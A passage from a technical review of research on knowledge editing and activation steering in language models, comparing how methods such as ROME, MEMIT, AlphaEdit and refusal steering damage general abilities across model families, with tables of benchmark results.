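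Correcting the edit to use k̄ throughout kept the models from collapsing, but they mostly failed to learn the new fact in the cases that had previously caused collapse. Success rates there were 5 percent in GPT-2 XL, 31 percent in GPT-J and 19 percent in Llama 2. The edit stored the fact under a key that the model does not produce when the subject comes first. Putting a random text before the prompt at test time raised success to between 91 and 100 percent, but the models gave the new answer to only 17 to 33 percent of rephrased prompts. A user would also have to add such a text to every affected prompt.

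### Stricter locality tests

Locality tests can be made more sensitive by mentioning the edited subject in otherwise unrelated prompts. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre then made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" as well.

Their test, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows neighbourhood scores for GPT-2 XL after single edits.

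| | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78% | 52% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |

The unedited model also does worse on the new test, probably because models tend to repeat words they have just read. ROME should therefore be compared with the unedited model's 52 percent, and it scores 38 points lower. The ranking of the editing methods also reverses, with constrained fine-tuning moving from the worst score on the old test to the best on the new one, although Meng and colleagues found that it often fails when someone rephrases the question. The pattern resembles the one in unlearned models, where a single word from the forget set can spoil an answer on another subject.

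Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the edited and original models on the same prompts. This measure compares the probabilities of every possible next token instead of only two. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, the divergence was 22 times higher when the edited statement came before the prompt. This test is stricter, but it still covers only prompts close to the edit, so it does not measure whether the model can still do arithmetic or summarise a document.

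### Many edits in a row

In practice, a developer would make many edits to the same model. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editors on GPT-2 XL, Llama 1 and Llama 2 with eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarisation and dialogue. Scores fell unevenly as edits accumulated. A single edit with KN, an editor that rewrites individual neurons, brought the models' scores close to zero on every task.

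Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the accumulated weight changes. After one ROME edit of GPT-2 XL, 20 percent of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7 percent from their original values. After 15 edits, 73 percent had changed that much. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40 percent of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and discards the rest. This preserved over 94 percent of the editing performance and reduced the damage on most tasks, but did little for sentiment analysis.

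*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both without chat training. Besides KN and ROME, it used MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers, and PMET, a related method. The table gives MMLU accuracy.

| Editor | Edits | Llama 2 7B (45.9 before) | Mistral 7B (62.3 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 10 | 0 | 62.3 |
| ROME | 50 | 27.0 | 38.6 |
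| ROME | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 44.3 | 24.6 |
| MEMIT | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 10 | 45.9 | 62.0 |
| PMET | 20 | 45.9 | 0 |
| PMET | 1,000 | 45.7 | 0 |

With PMET, Llama 2 kept its score through 1,000 edits, while Mistral had lost almost nothing after 10 edits but scored zero after 20. Guessing would give 25 percent, so a score of zero means the model no longer produced usable answers. After very many edits, the models returned empty strings or random characters.

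These results do not show that Mistral is the more fragile family. With KN, ten edits silenced Llama 2 but left Mistral's MMLU score unchanged. Li and colleagues also took each model's settings from EasyEdit, a standard software package, so PMET's settings for Mistral may have been poor. Studies of the same model and editor can also get different results. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues also used EasyEdit. They made 107 ordinary ROME edits in a row to Llama 2 and saw almost no loss on MMLU or five other tests. With 107 edits from their list of collapse cases, perplexity passed 100 billion. The choice of edits can therefore matter greatly, although it may not fully explain the disagreement.

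Li and colleagues report that after ten edits with ROME, MMLU accuracy was 25 percent in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 23 percent at 2.8 billion, 2 percent at 6.9 billion and 3 percent at 12 billion. These figures don't support their conclusion that editing damages larger models less.

Their safety results can also mislead, because a broken model can look safer than a working one. On ToxiGen, a two-choice test of whether a model recognises hateful statements, Mistral's accuracy rose from 42 to 57 percent after 100 ROME edits, by which point its MMLU score was zero. Many of the other broken models scored exactly 56.67 or 43.33 percent. These scores add up to 100, as they would if each model gave one fixed answer to every question.

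### AlphaEdit's guarantee

*AlphaEdit* (2024) takes a different approach to protecting what a model already knows. Instead of limiting the size of an edit, it limits the directions in which the edit can act. Let K₀ be a matrix of keys for knowledge that should stay the same. AlphaEdit computes a projection P with PK₀ = 0 and applies it to every update Δ. The edited layer then treats the old keys exactly as before:

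(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

Suppose keys had only three coordinates and all the protected keys were zero in the third. P would then erase the first two coordinates, so an edit for the key (3, 1, 2) could use only the third coordinate, 2. Every protected key is zero there, so no protected output changes, however large the edit is. But an edit for the key (3, 1, 0) would be impossible, and later edits would have to share the one free coordinate.

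The guarantee applies only to the sampled keys. A model needs many other keys to reason or write, and AlphaEdit protects them only if they lie in the same directions as the sampled ones. AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to facts from earlier edits, because accumulated edits can interfere with one another in the remaining space.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of several models, in batches of 100. Both scores in the table compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model that chose at random would get 50 percent.

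| Model | New answer preferred | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8% → 99% | 89% → 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% → 97% | 87% → 66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16% → 100% | 84% → 80% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13% → 45% | 86% → 55% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46% → 49% | 54% → 50% |

AlphaEdit worked best on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where both scores ended near 50 percent. On the ZsRE dataset, Gemma's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 12 to 0.5 percent. Phi-3 was already close to random before editing, so we can learn little about AlphaEdit from its results.

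The failure remained after Suresh and Hariharan corrected an error in how their tests handled Gemma's tokenizer. They suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step in Gemma 2, which rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before it joins the residual stream. AlphaEdit computes its update as if that output were added without rescaling. The explanation is plausible, but they did not isolate the step in an experiment.

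On Llama 3 8B, they continued to 10,000 edits and also tested general ability. Scores on several tasks began to fall after about 5,000 to 7,000 edits. By the end, scores had dropped from about 0.6 to about 0.1 on MMLU, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions. The score on the refusal test XSTest held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

Some of these results need checking. At 5,000 edits, all four models in this experiment preferred the new answer in 48 or 49 percent of cases. GPT-J then returned to 98 percent at 10,000 edits, which would be odd if the earlier edits had permanently damaged it. Suresh and Hariharan say the recovery may come from the evaluation. They also found incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though the probability-based scores matched the original paper. They could not tell whether the editing or the software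 caused the incoherent text.

### Perfect edits in a model reduced to guessing

Suresh and Hariharan did not measure general ability on Qwen, Gemma or Phi-3, so Qwen's excellent scores do not show that the model was intact. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) reports that after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 7B still gave the new answer every time and its locality looked normal, but its MMLU accuracy had fallen from 63 to 27.5 percent, close to guessing.

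MEMIT left the same Qwen model at 60.5 percent but reduced Mistral 7B to 24 percent. Anand calls the pattern idiosyncratic, which fits the evidence better than any ranking of families. Anand used the published settings, except that the statistics on typical keys came from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. The smaller sample may have contributed to the collapses, although MEMIT used the same statistics on Qwen and did little harm.

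Newer editing methods seem to preserve a model's abilities through more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that three of them largely preserved Llama 3 8B's scores on five language tasks through 30,000 edits, while scores fell quickly with other methods. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports losses of no more than about 1 point on three such tasks after 500 edits of Qwen2.5 7B. In the same test, scores with RECT fell to near zero after 100 edits. Both papers present new methods. Short classification tasks like these may also miss losses in reasoning or writing.

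Any weight matrix amplifies some directions much more than others. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits damage a model's general abilities by gradually distorting the most amplified directions, which those abilities depend on. Its remedy, REVIVE, preserved general abilities in several models by filtering out the part of each edit that would interfere with these directions.

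One of Anand's controls also suggests that the damage depends on an edit's direction as well as its size. The edits raised perplexity from 9.8 to 29, while a random change of the same length to the same layers left it at 9.9. Larger random changes did damage the model.

### Damage that perplexity and benchmarks miss

Anand's main experiment was about a subtler ability. Many assistants answer partly from memory and partly from documents that a search system retrieves, so they must decide which to believe when the two disagree. Anand chose 174 facts that the unedited Qwen model knew confidently and that shared no subject with the edits. Each came with passages that agreed with the model's memory or contradicted it, and Anand measured

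M = log P(the other answer) − log P(the remembered answer)

M is positive if the model prefers the other answer. The further M is from zero, the more confident the model is in its choice. A useful assistant should be right more often when it is confident, so that it can decline to answer when it is not. Anand ranked the decisions by confidence, calculated the error rate among those above each possible cut-off, and averaged these rates.

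| Qwen2.5 7B after 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.8 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random change of the same size as the gentle adapter | 62.5 | 9.9 | 0.5 points |
| Low-rank adapter, gentle settings | 62.8 | 29.0 | 10.7 points |
| MEMIT | 60.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 points |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5 | 30.7 | 16.4 points |
| Most severe random change | 37.3 | 26.0 | 8.8 points |

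The gentle adapter and AlphaEdit ended with almost the same perplexity, but one model kept its MMLU score and the other scored at chance. MEMIT barely raised perplexity but made the model much worse at judging when to trust a document. Measuring perplexity takes little compute and can warn of collapse, but a moderate value does not show which abilities remain.

The gentle adapter may have removed a little of the model's knowledge even though the MMLU score didn't change. All of Anand's MMLU scores are multiples of 1/400, which suggests a sample of 400 questions and a margin of error of nearly 5 points. But lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the main result, because even the most severe random change, which lowered the MMLU score by 25 points, raised the error rate by less than MEMIT did.

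The harm also appeared in ordinary answers. Anand gave the models a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question. Accuracy fell from 59 percent before editing to 45 percent after MEMIT and 47 percent after the gentle adapter. This was a stress test, since real searches rarely return such a set. Still, a bank that used 1,000 edits to update its branch managers' names might find its assistant more likely to quote last year's fees.

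The size of the effect is uncertain for other families. In Mistral, the gentle adapter raised the average error rate by 4.7, 9.0 or 14.9 points, depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits. Anand also could not trace the harm in Qwen to one layer. MEMIT changes five layers, and applying any one of the five changes alone barely affected how widely the model's preferences between memory and document varied, so checking each layer separately would have revealed nothing wrong. Removing any one change from the full edit undid only about half of the effect.

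## Which properties of a model explain the differences?

Two explanations have good experimental support. A push of the same length is a much stronger intervention in some models than in others, and settings tuned on one model often work poorly on another. Researchers have shown both by changing only the settings on a single model. For most other proposed causes, they have either observed that a property and the damage occur together, or changed the property without measuring the damage.

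| Possible cause | Has anyone changed it while holding the rest fixed? | Support as a cause of differences between families |
|---|---|---|
| Settings reused from another model | Yes, often, within single models | Strong |
| Activation scale | Yes, by resizing the push within a model | Strong wherever doses are unmatched |
| Overlap between concepts | Yes, within single models | Strong within a model, untested between families |
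| Post-training method | Nearly, in three base models | Moderate |
| Depth at which a concept forms | Partly, because the dose changed too | Moderate |
| Massive activations, uneven variance | Yes, in small models that nobody steered | Weak |
| Normalization layers | Yes, in small models that nobody steered | Weak |
| Distillation | No | A guess |

### Activation scale

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen and Gemma models along directions for groups of diseases, built from hospital discharge notes. The typical vector for these directions had a length of 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B and 18.1 in Qwen3-8B. Adding a steering vector of length 30 would therefore be a change 1.7 times as long as the typical vector in Qwen but less than a twentieth as long in Gemma. A strength that steered Qwen had no effect in Gemma until the researchers adjusted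 it to Gemma's scale. They changed only the strength, so the mismatch in scale explains the failure.

Published steering strengths reflect such gaps. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested existing steering methods at strengths that earlier work had recommended for each model: 3 to 4 for Mistral 7B, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5 7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon 7B.

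The paper's own method rescales every activation to length 1 before steering and restores the original length afterwards. On a test of truthfulness, it worked best at strengths of about 0.4 in Qwen2.5, 0.6 in Llama 3.1 and 0.7 in Mistral. The best strengths for Qwen2.5 and Mistral differed by less than a factor of two, with Qwen2.5 needing the weaker push, whereas the strengths recommended without rescaling differed by a factor of four. The comparison is rough because the methods also differ in other ways, but it suggests that most of the gap in raw strengths comes from the scale of the activations.

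One average activation length per layer is usually accurate enough to calculate a relative dose. In the four models that Dalili and colleagues steered, the standard deviation of last-token activation lengths was at most 8.5 percent of the average in every layer after the first three.

The length of an activation also seems to carry little information about the concept it represents. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested how accurately texts can be classified from activations. For truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 81.6 percent with the whole activation, 81.1 percent with its direction alone and 53.8 percent with its length alone, where guessing would give about 50 percent. If one family has longer activations than another, the difference is therefore mostly one of scale.

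However, matching the scale does not make steering safe. In the same paper, rotating activations without changing their length still raised perplexity sharply at high strengths. Dalili and colleagues found an even clearer case in Llama 3.1. Their method includes a check that weakens or turns off steering on prompts unlike those used to build it. Neither GSM8K nor MMLU accuracy fell with the check, but without it, accuracy fell from 48.7 to 0.6 percent on GSM8K and from 61.6 to 44.4 percent on MMLU, even though every activation kept its length.

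### Does compression lengthen activations?

Raw steering strengths are easy to misinterpret, even when researchers report them carefully. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used strengths of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to how the two sets of feature vectors were scaled. But its steering formula divides each vector by its length, which should cancel any difference in scale. Gemma's longer activations are a more likely reason for the gap.

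A similar doubt applies to the strengths used in *Rule vs. Consequence*, where 60 in Qwen2.5 and 2 in Llama 3.1 gave equal relative doses. Eugenie Shi, who ran the experiment, attributes the large Qwen figure to quantization, which compressed the model to 4 bits per weight.

Compression may have inflated Qwen's activation length, but it can't explain the gap between the models. Shi also compressed the Llama model to 4 bits, and a strength of 2 at the same relative dose of 0.14 implies that its activations were only about 14 long. Shi did not repeat the experiment at full precision, so the claim that compression raised Qwen's activation length from about 50 to about 430 has not been tested directly.

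Wu and colleagues made such a comparison with milder compression, steering a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 16 bits and again at 8 bits. The average effects were 4.9 and 4.3, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Massive activations

Relative dose can be misleading when a few values make up most of an activation's length. Researchers usually call a value "massive" if it is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

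*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) traced how these values arise. The feed-forward parts of Llama and Qwen models multiply two intermediate vectors element by element. Early in the network, a few of these products become very large, and the feed-forward part writes the result into the residual stream, where the large values stay without any layer producing them again. Near the end, another feed-forward part adds values of the opposite sign. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest value on the first token was −300.5 in the early layers, and a late layer produced +299.75 at the same position in the vector.

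Massive activations act as constants. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) replaced them with their averages from other texts, and perplexity hardly changed. The effect of setting them to zero varied widely between models.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | With massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
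| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

An intervention that disturbed these values could ruin Mistral and leave Gemma 2 9B almost unharmed. But the Gemma models differ greatly among themselves, so a model's family doesn't reliably predict its vulnerability. Owen and colleagues looked for a clear sign that distinguishes the vulnerable models and did not find one. They also did not test whether ordinary steering disturbs these values enough to cause damage.

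### The first token changes the comparison

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports peak activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. The study recorded activations only at words in ordinary sentences, so it would miss Llama's largest values, which usually occur on the start token. Qwen2.5 has no start token by default, so its peak can occur on the first word of a sentence.

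Raman and colleagues included the first position in both families and found a peak of 9,057 in Qwen2.5 7B, about 30 times the peak of 300 in Llama 3.1 8B. The two comparisons use Qwen models of different sizes, so they don't match exactly. Qwen2.5 does have much larger peaks than Llama, but the 200-fold gap probably exaggerates the difference.

Including or excluding the first token can reverse a result. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates how much of a model's depth is useful and compares the estimate with a reference value. In Gemma 3 12B, the gap was −17 percent with the start token and +35 percent without it. The paper also found that the first token's activation in five Qwen 3.5 models reached a maximum of 3.4 to 5.7 times the usual length, depending on the model, so extreme peaks may not be a lasting feature of the Qwen family.

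A single token can also distort an average length. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two largest values that Raman and colleagues found, 9,057 and 5,757, would give the first token a length of about 10,700. If the other 27 tokens in a prompt had a length of 50, the average would be about 430, which is as large as the rise that Shi attributes to compression. The match may be a coincidence, because Shi recorded activations at the last token of each prompt. But anyone comparing relative doses needs to know which tokens were averaged.

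### Uneven variance

Massive activations can make a model's activations appear to vary in only a few directions. Li and Subramani counted the directions needed to explain most of the variance at each layer. The number fell gradually with depth in Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2, but in Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia it dropped to very few in the middle layers and rose again at the end.

Steering was less effective in the layers with this collapse, but this is only a correlation. Li and Subramani steered grammatical features, for example from the past tense to the "-ing" form, and used a classifier trained on the activations to check whether the form had changed. They did not test whether steering made the model's text worse.

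The collapse may also reflect a few unusual tokens rather than the typical activation. Suppose 3 percent of the sampled tokens come first in a sentence and have a value of 8,000 in one dimension, while all other tokens have a value of zero there. The variance in that dimension is 0.03 × 0.97 × 8,000², or about 1.9 million. If each of 1,500 other dimensions has a variance of 1, that one dimension accounts for 99.9 percent of the total variance, even though 97 percent of the tokens have perfectly even activations.

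*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also found that models with longer activations tended to be less robust to random noise, even when the noise was scaled to the length of each model's activations. Pythia and StarCoder, which had long activations in the first layer, were less robust, while OpenLLaMA had the shortest activations and was the most robust. The paper attributes this to the larger absolute amount of noise, but length alone should not matter when the noise is proportional to it.

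Uneven activations could explain the differences between model families. Suppose an activation consists of 4,096 numbers that are all about 1, so its length is 64. Noise with a tenth of that length changes each number by about 0.1. If one of the numbers is 1,000 instead, the activation's length rises to about 1,002, and noise with a tenth of that length changes each number by about 1.6, which is larger than nearly all of the original numbers.

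The best-controlled evidence on massive activations comes from small models. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters on the same data and varied only selected parts of the design. Vemula measured how uneven the activations were by dividing the average size of the largest dimension by that of the median dimension. This ratio was 28.3 in the larger standard model, and normalizing the query and key vectors used in attention reduced it to 6.8.

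Vemula also tested whether models need massive activations because the residual stream must serve as both a workspace and the final answer. Adding a separate channel for the answer did not remove them. A large value formed again in the new channel, with a ratio of 7.0, and was concentrated more strongly on the first token. All versions predicted text about equally well. These experiments identify one cause of uneven activations, but they don't show that unevenness makes steering more harmful, because Vemula did not steer the models.

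### Normalization layers

The most common form of the rescaling that each layer applies before computing with the residual stream is

norm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ · hᵢ ÷ √(average of h²)

where hᵢ is one number in the activation and γᵢ is a factor that the model learned for that position. The division removes the activation's overall length.

Two pushes with the same relative dose can still have unequal effects because normalization multiplies each dimension by its own factor γ. If γ is 4 in one dimension and 0.5 in another, a push along the first reaches the next layer eight times as strongly as an equal push along the second. Raman and colleagues found that this rescaling increases the number of dimensions with unusually large values. Measuring the dose after normalization would account for the rescaling, but the steering studies usually measure it before.

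Gemma models have additional normalization layers after each attention and feed-forward block. Owen and colleagues report that activations in Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, roughly the limit of one common 16-bit format, and that developers traced the problem to how successive normalization layers interact. These layers may therefore be one reason why Gemma's activation vectors are so long and why a push of fixed size has so little effect. Suresh and Hariharan suspected the same layers when AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2, but they didn't isolate the layers' effect either.

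Owen and colleagues also trained Llama-style models with 1 billion parameters and replaced the normalization layers with a simpler function. This change, combined with a method that keeps the weights from varying too widely, reduced massive activations and preserved performance on ordinary tasks. As with Vemula's models, nobody has compared how these versions respond to steering.

### The depth at which a concept forms

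Raj's best layers for steering were deeper in Qwen2.5 than in Llama or Mistral, but other experiments do not show that each family has one typical depth. In Shi's *Rule vs. Consequence*, the two ways of framing a moral question were easiest to tell apart at 36 percent of the depth in Qwen2.5, 34 percent in Llama 3.1 and 47 percent in Mistral, so the best layer in Qwen2.5 was about as deep as in Llama and shallower than in Mistral. Shi chose layers by how well they separated the two framings, whereas Raj chose them by how strongly steering changed the answers, and these criteria could lead to different layers.

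Post-training may have little influence on which layer is best for a refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected layer 11 of 32 in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 23 of 42 in two versions of Gemma 2 9B. The difference between the two families was therefore present before post-training.

The choice of layer can also determine how much damage steering does. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) steered Qwen3 8B toward refusal. MMLU accuracy stayed relatively stable when they steered the layers with the largest causal effect on refusal, which were mostly near the end of the network, but collapsed when they steered the layers where the refusal direction was most prominent.

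The model was the same in both cases, so this is more than a correlation. But activations usually grow longer toward the end of a network, and Nguyen and colleagues do not appear to have adjusted the strength of their interventions for this. An intervention of fixed size would then be weaker relative to the activations in later layers. They would need to repeat the comparison at equal relative strengths to separate the effect of depth from that of strength.

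### Distillation in Gemma 2

Google trained Gemma 2 9B by distillation, which means training a model to match the predictions of a larger one. Da Silva and colleagues identify it as the only model in their comparison whose internal behavior was very different from the others'. When they converted its early-layer activations into next-token probabilities, the top token already had a probability of nearly 1.

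Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B to refuse harmful requests in three different ways, and the three refusal directions became more similar in the middle layers than they did in Llama or Qwen. They hypothesize that distillation might also explain this pattern.

Neither team compared a distilled model with an otherwise identical one that learned from ordinary text. Gemma 2 also has extra normalization layers, activations with very large norms and its own tokenizer. Any of these could produce the unusual behaviour, so there is no good reason yet to single out distillation.

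### Post-training method

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most careful test of post-training. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, which had no chat training, and trained each with three methods. The first taught the model to imitate good answers, the second added written reasoning about whether a request was safe, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of better and worse answers. The training settings were the same throughout, but the data were closely matched rather than identical because ORPO needs pairs.

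The method strongly affected how often the models refused harmless prompts from XSTest, even without any intervention.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| Pairs of answers (ORPO) | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

*Share of harmless prompts refused.*

The three families had nearly identical over-refusal rates after ORPO but differed by more than 40 percentage points after training with reasoning. Two chat models from different families may therefore differ in over-refusal because their developers trained them differently. An intervention that pushes both models toward refusal would then start from a different over-refusal rate in each.

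Nguyen and colleagues then steered the Llama models toward refusal and tested them on 200 MMLU questions.

| Llama 3.1 8B trained by | No steering | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.5% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 31.5% | 24.5% | 4.0% |
| Pairs of answers (ORPO) | 28.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Guessing would give 25 percent, so these models had little accuracy to lose. Scores far below 25 percent mean the models had largely stopped giving usable answers. Training with reasoning seems to have protected Llama from the weaker push but not from the stronger one. With so few questions, differences of a few points could be noise.

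Gemma's accuracy hardly changed at strengths up to 20 with any of the training methods. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety and general ability overlap in Llama's activations and are separate in Gemma's. A simpler explanation is that the vectors were longer relative to Llama's activations than to Gemma's. By Bhandari and Wade's averages, a vector of length 10 is slightly longer than a typical activation in Llama 3.1, while one of length 20 is 5 percent as long as a typical activation in Gemma 2. These averages come from other versions of the models and other layers, so the relative lengths are approximate, but they differ by a factor of about 20.

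Another experiment shows that later training changes a model's response to the same vector. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* took a refusal vector from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to a fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model refused 85 percent of inputs, more than the base model did with the same vector. Meta's official chat version was harder to steer with it. The three versions share an architecture and initial training, so the difference must come from later training. That training differed in both data and method, so either could be responsible.

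### Overlap between concepts

When two concepts' directions are not at right angles, pushing an activation along one also moves it along the other, by the length of the push times the cosine of the angle between them. If the push is half as long as the activation and the cosine is 0.2, the activation moves by a tenth of its length along the unwanted direction.

Within a single model, there is good evidence that overlap causes damage, because the damage changed when researchers changed the overlap. X-Boundary's training penalty separated refusals from harmless borderline prompts and made rerouted models refuse fewer harmless requests. In unlearning, Dang and colleagues made the retain texts more similar to the forget texts, and Zephyr either forgot almost nothing or lost much of its general knowledge. But nobody has measured whether the families with more damage also have more overlap. Nguyen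 and colleagues inferred the overlap in Llama from the loss of accuracy that it was supposed to explain.

Directions can also interfere without visibly overlapping. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a text's position along the direction for moral framing was almost unrelated to its position along the direction for the verdict, with an absolute correlation of at most 0.03 in all three models. Yet steering Qwen2.5 along the framing direction changed its verdicts. Steering along random vectors changed them a little under half as much, so any sufficiently strong steering has some effect.

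Wu and colleagues found that intervening on a single neuron, which might avoid overlap, damaged the text without producing the concept, even when they chose the most concept-selective neuron and fixed it at a chosen value. Intervening on a direction spread over many dimensions did produce the concept.

### Settings tuned on another model

Some apparent differences between models disappear when researchers tune the intervention for each model. Wu and colleagues steered five Qwen3 models and counted how many concepts passed a set of checks. For example, a concept's steering vector had to make that concept more likely than a similar one, and random vectors had to fail.

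| Qwen3 model | Same layer and strength for all | Chosen for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% |
| 4B | 25% | 79% |
| 8B | 50% | 79% |
| 14B | 25% | 75% |

*Share of concepts that passed.*

With shared settings, the 1.7-billion-parameter model seemed more than three times as steerable as the next larger one. Most of that gap vanished when the settings were chosen using separate concepts. Steering worked best at about 80 percent of the model's depth in all five models, but the shared settings applied it two-thirds of the way through. The two sets of results come from somewhat different procedures, so the exact improvement for each model is uncertain.

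These figures measure whether steering works, but the damage from other interventions depends just as much on settings. A new recipe for rerouting Llama 3 raised compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts by 37 percentage points. Moving adaptive RMU to a different layer of Mistral changed its MMLU score by more than 20 points. Few of the measured gaps between families are larger than these. If researchers develop a method on Llama and reuse its settings on Qwen, the extra damage in Qwen might only result from tuning the method for Llama.

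### No architectural pattern in 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues looked for a feature that would predict which models respond badly to steering, but found no discernible pattern. They compared the number of layers, attention heads and key-value heads (which attention heads can share), the vocabulary size, the width of the activations, the type of attention, the activation function, and the length of text the model can process.

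They also tested whether true and false answers emerge at the same late layer because many recent models go through a second stage of initial training on higher-quality text. Saved versions of OLMo from the end of each stage behaved alike, and the pattern appeared early in the first stage, after 100 billion tokens. This suggests the second stage isn't the cause, but they caution that one model cannot settle the question.

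The null result is strong evidence against any simple rule such as "models with more layers are more fragile". It is weaker evidence against architectural explanations in general, because developers change many features at once and the effects of two features could cancel out. Da Silva and colleagues say they lacked the resources for controlled experiments. Their list of features also leaves out activation length and the placement of normalization layers. They mainly measured whether steering worked, rather than what else it damaged.

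Some differences between models remain even after extensive tuning, which limits how much poor tuning can explain. The function vector experiments covered every layer, eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads on each model. Even the best of these settings often failed to match the accuracy that the same model reached with five worked examples.

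## Can the damage be predicted before the intervention is applied?

Developers can predict some side effects of steering before they steer, but not reliably enough to skip testing. The best available method correctly predicts the direction of a side effect in about seven out of ten cases, but predicts its size poorly. For unlearning, the overlap between the forget and retain data indicates roughly how hard the task will be. Nobody has yet fitted a predictor of damage on one model family and shown that it works on another. Checking perplexity takes little compute and can reveal a bad edit, but only after the edit has been made.

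### Why comparing steering vectors fails

Before steering, developers often compare the new steering vector with the vectors for behaviours that should not change. For example, they expect steering toward conciseness to leave refusals unchanged if the cosine between the conciseness and refusal vectors is close to 0, and to increase refusals if it is clearly positive.

The check is mathematically flawed because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it gives the same prediction for the effect of steering with A on B as for the effect of steering with B on A. The actual effects can differ, as they do for thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure in Gemma-3-4B. If steering with A strengthens B but steering with B weakens A, any prediction from the cosine is right for one effect and wrong for the other.

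Ong and colleagues measured how often this happens. They built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours from about 50 pairs of prompts, and kept those that reliably changed the intended behaviour. This left 52 vectors for each of two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and 47 for Qwen2.5 7B. They tested each vector on 96 prompts at five steering strengths, sampling four answers each time. A separate model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

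The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each scored one. Each entry is the slope of a line through the scores, which shows how much the scored behaviour changes as steering gets stronger. Ong and colleagues limited the strengths to a range in which perplexity rose by no more than 20 percent, so the side effects occur in text that still looks fluent.

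The researchers found a significant side effect in 33 percent of the pairs of behaviours they tested in the smaller Gemma model, 49 percent in the larger one and 50 percent in Qwen. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of intervention strengths, while random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points. When two behaviours each affected the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. These opposite signs are unlikely to be due to chance, because at least 95 percent of the pairs that showed them kept both signs when the researchers split the prompts into random halves.

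Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several corrected versions explained 23 percent. Pairs of behaviours that affect each other in opposite directions can't alone account for the weak result, since most pairs that affect each other do so in the same direction. Raj also found only a weak link between the geometry of steering vectors and how well their effects transferred.

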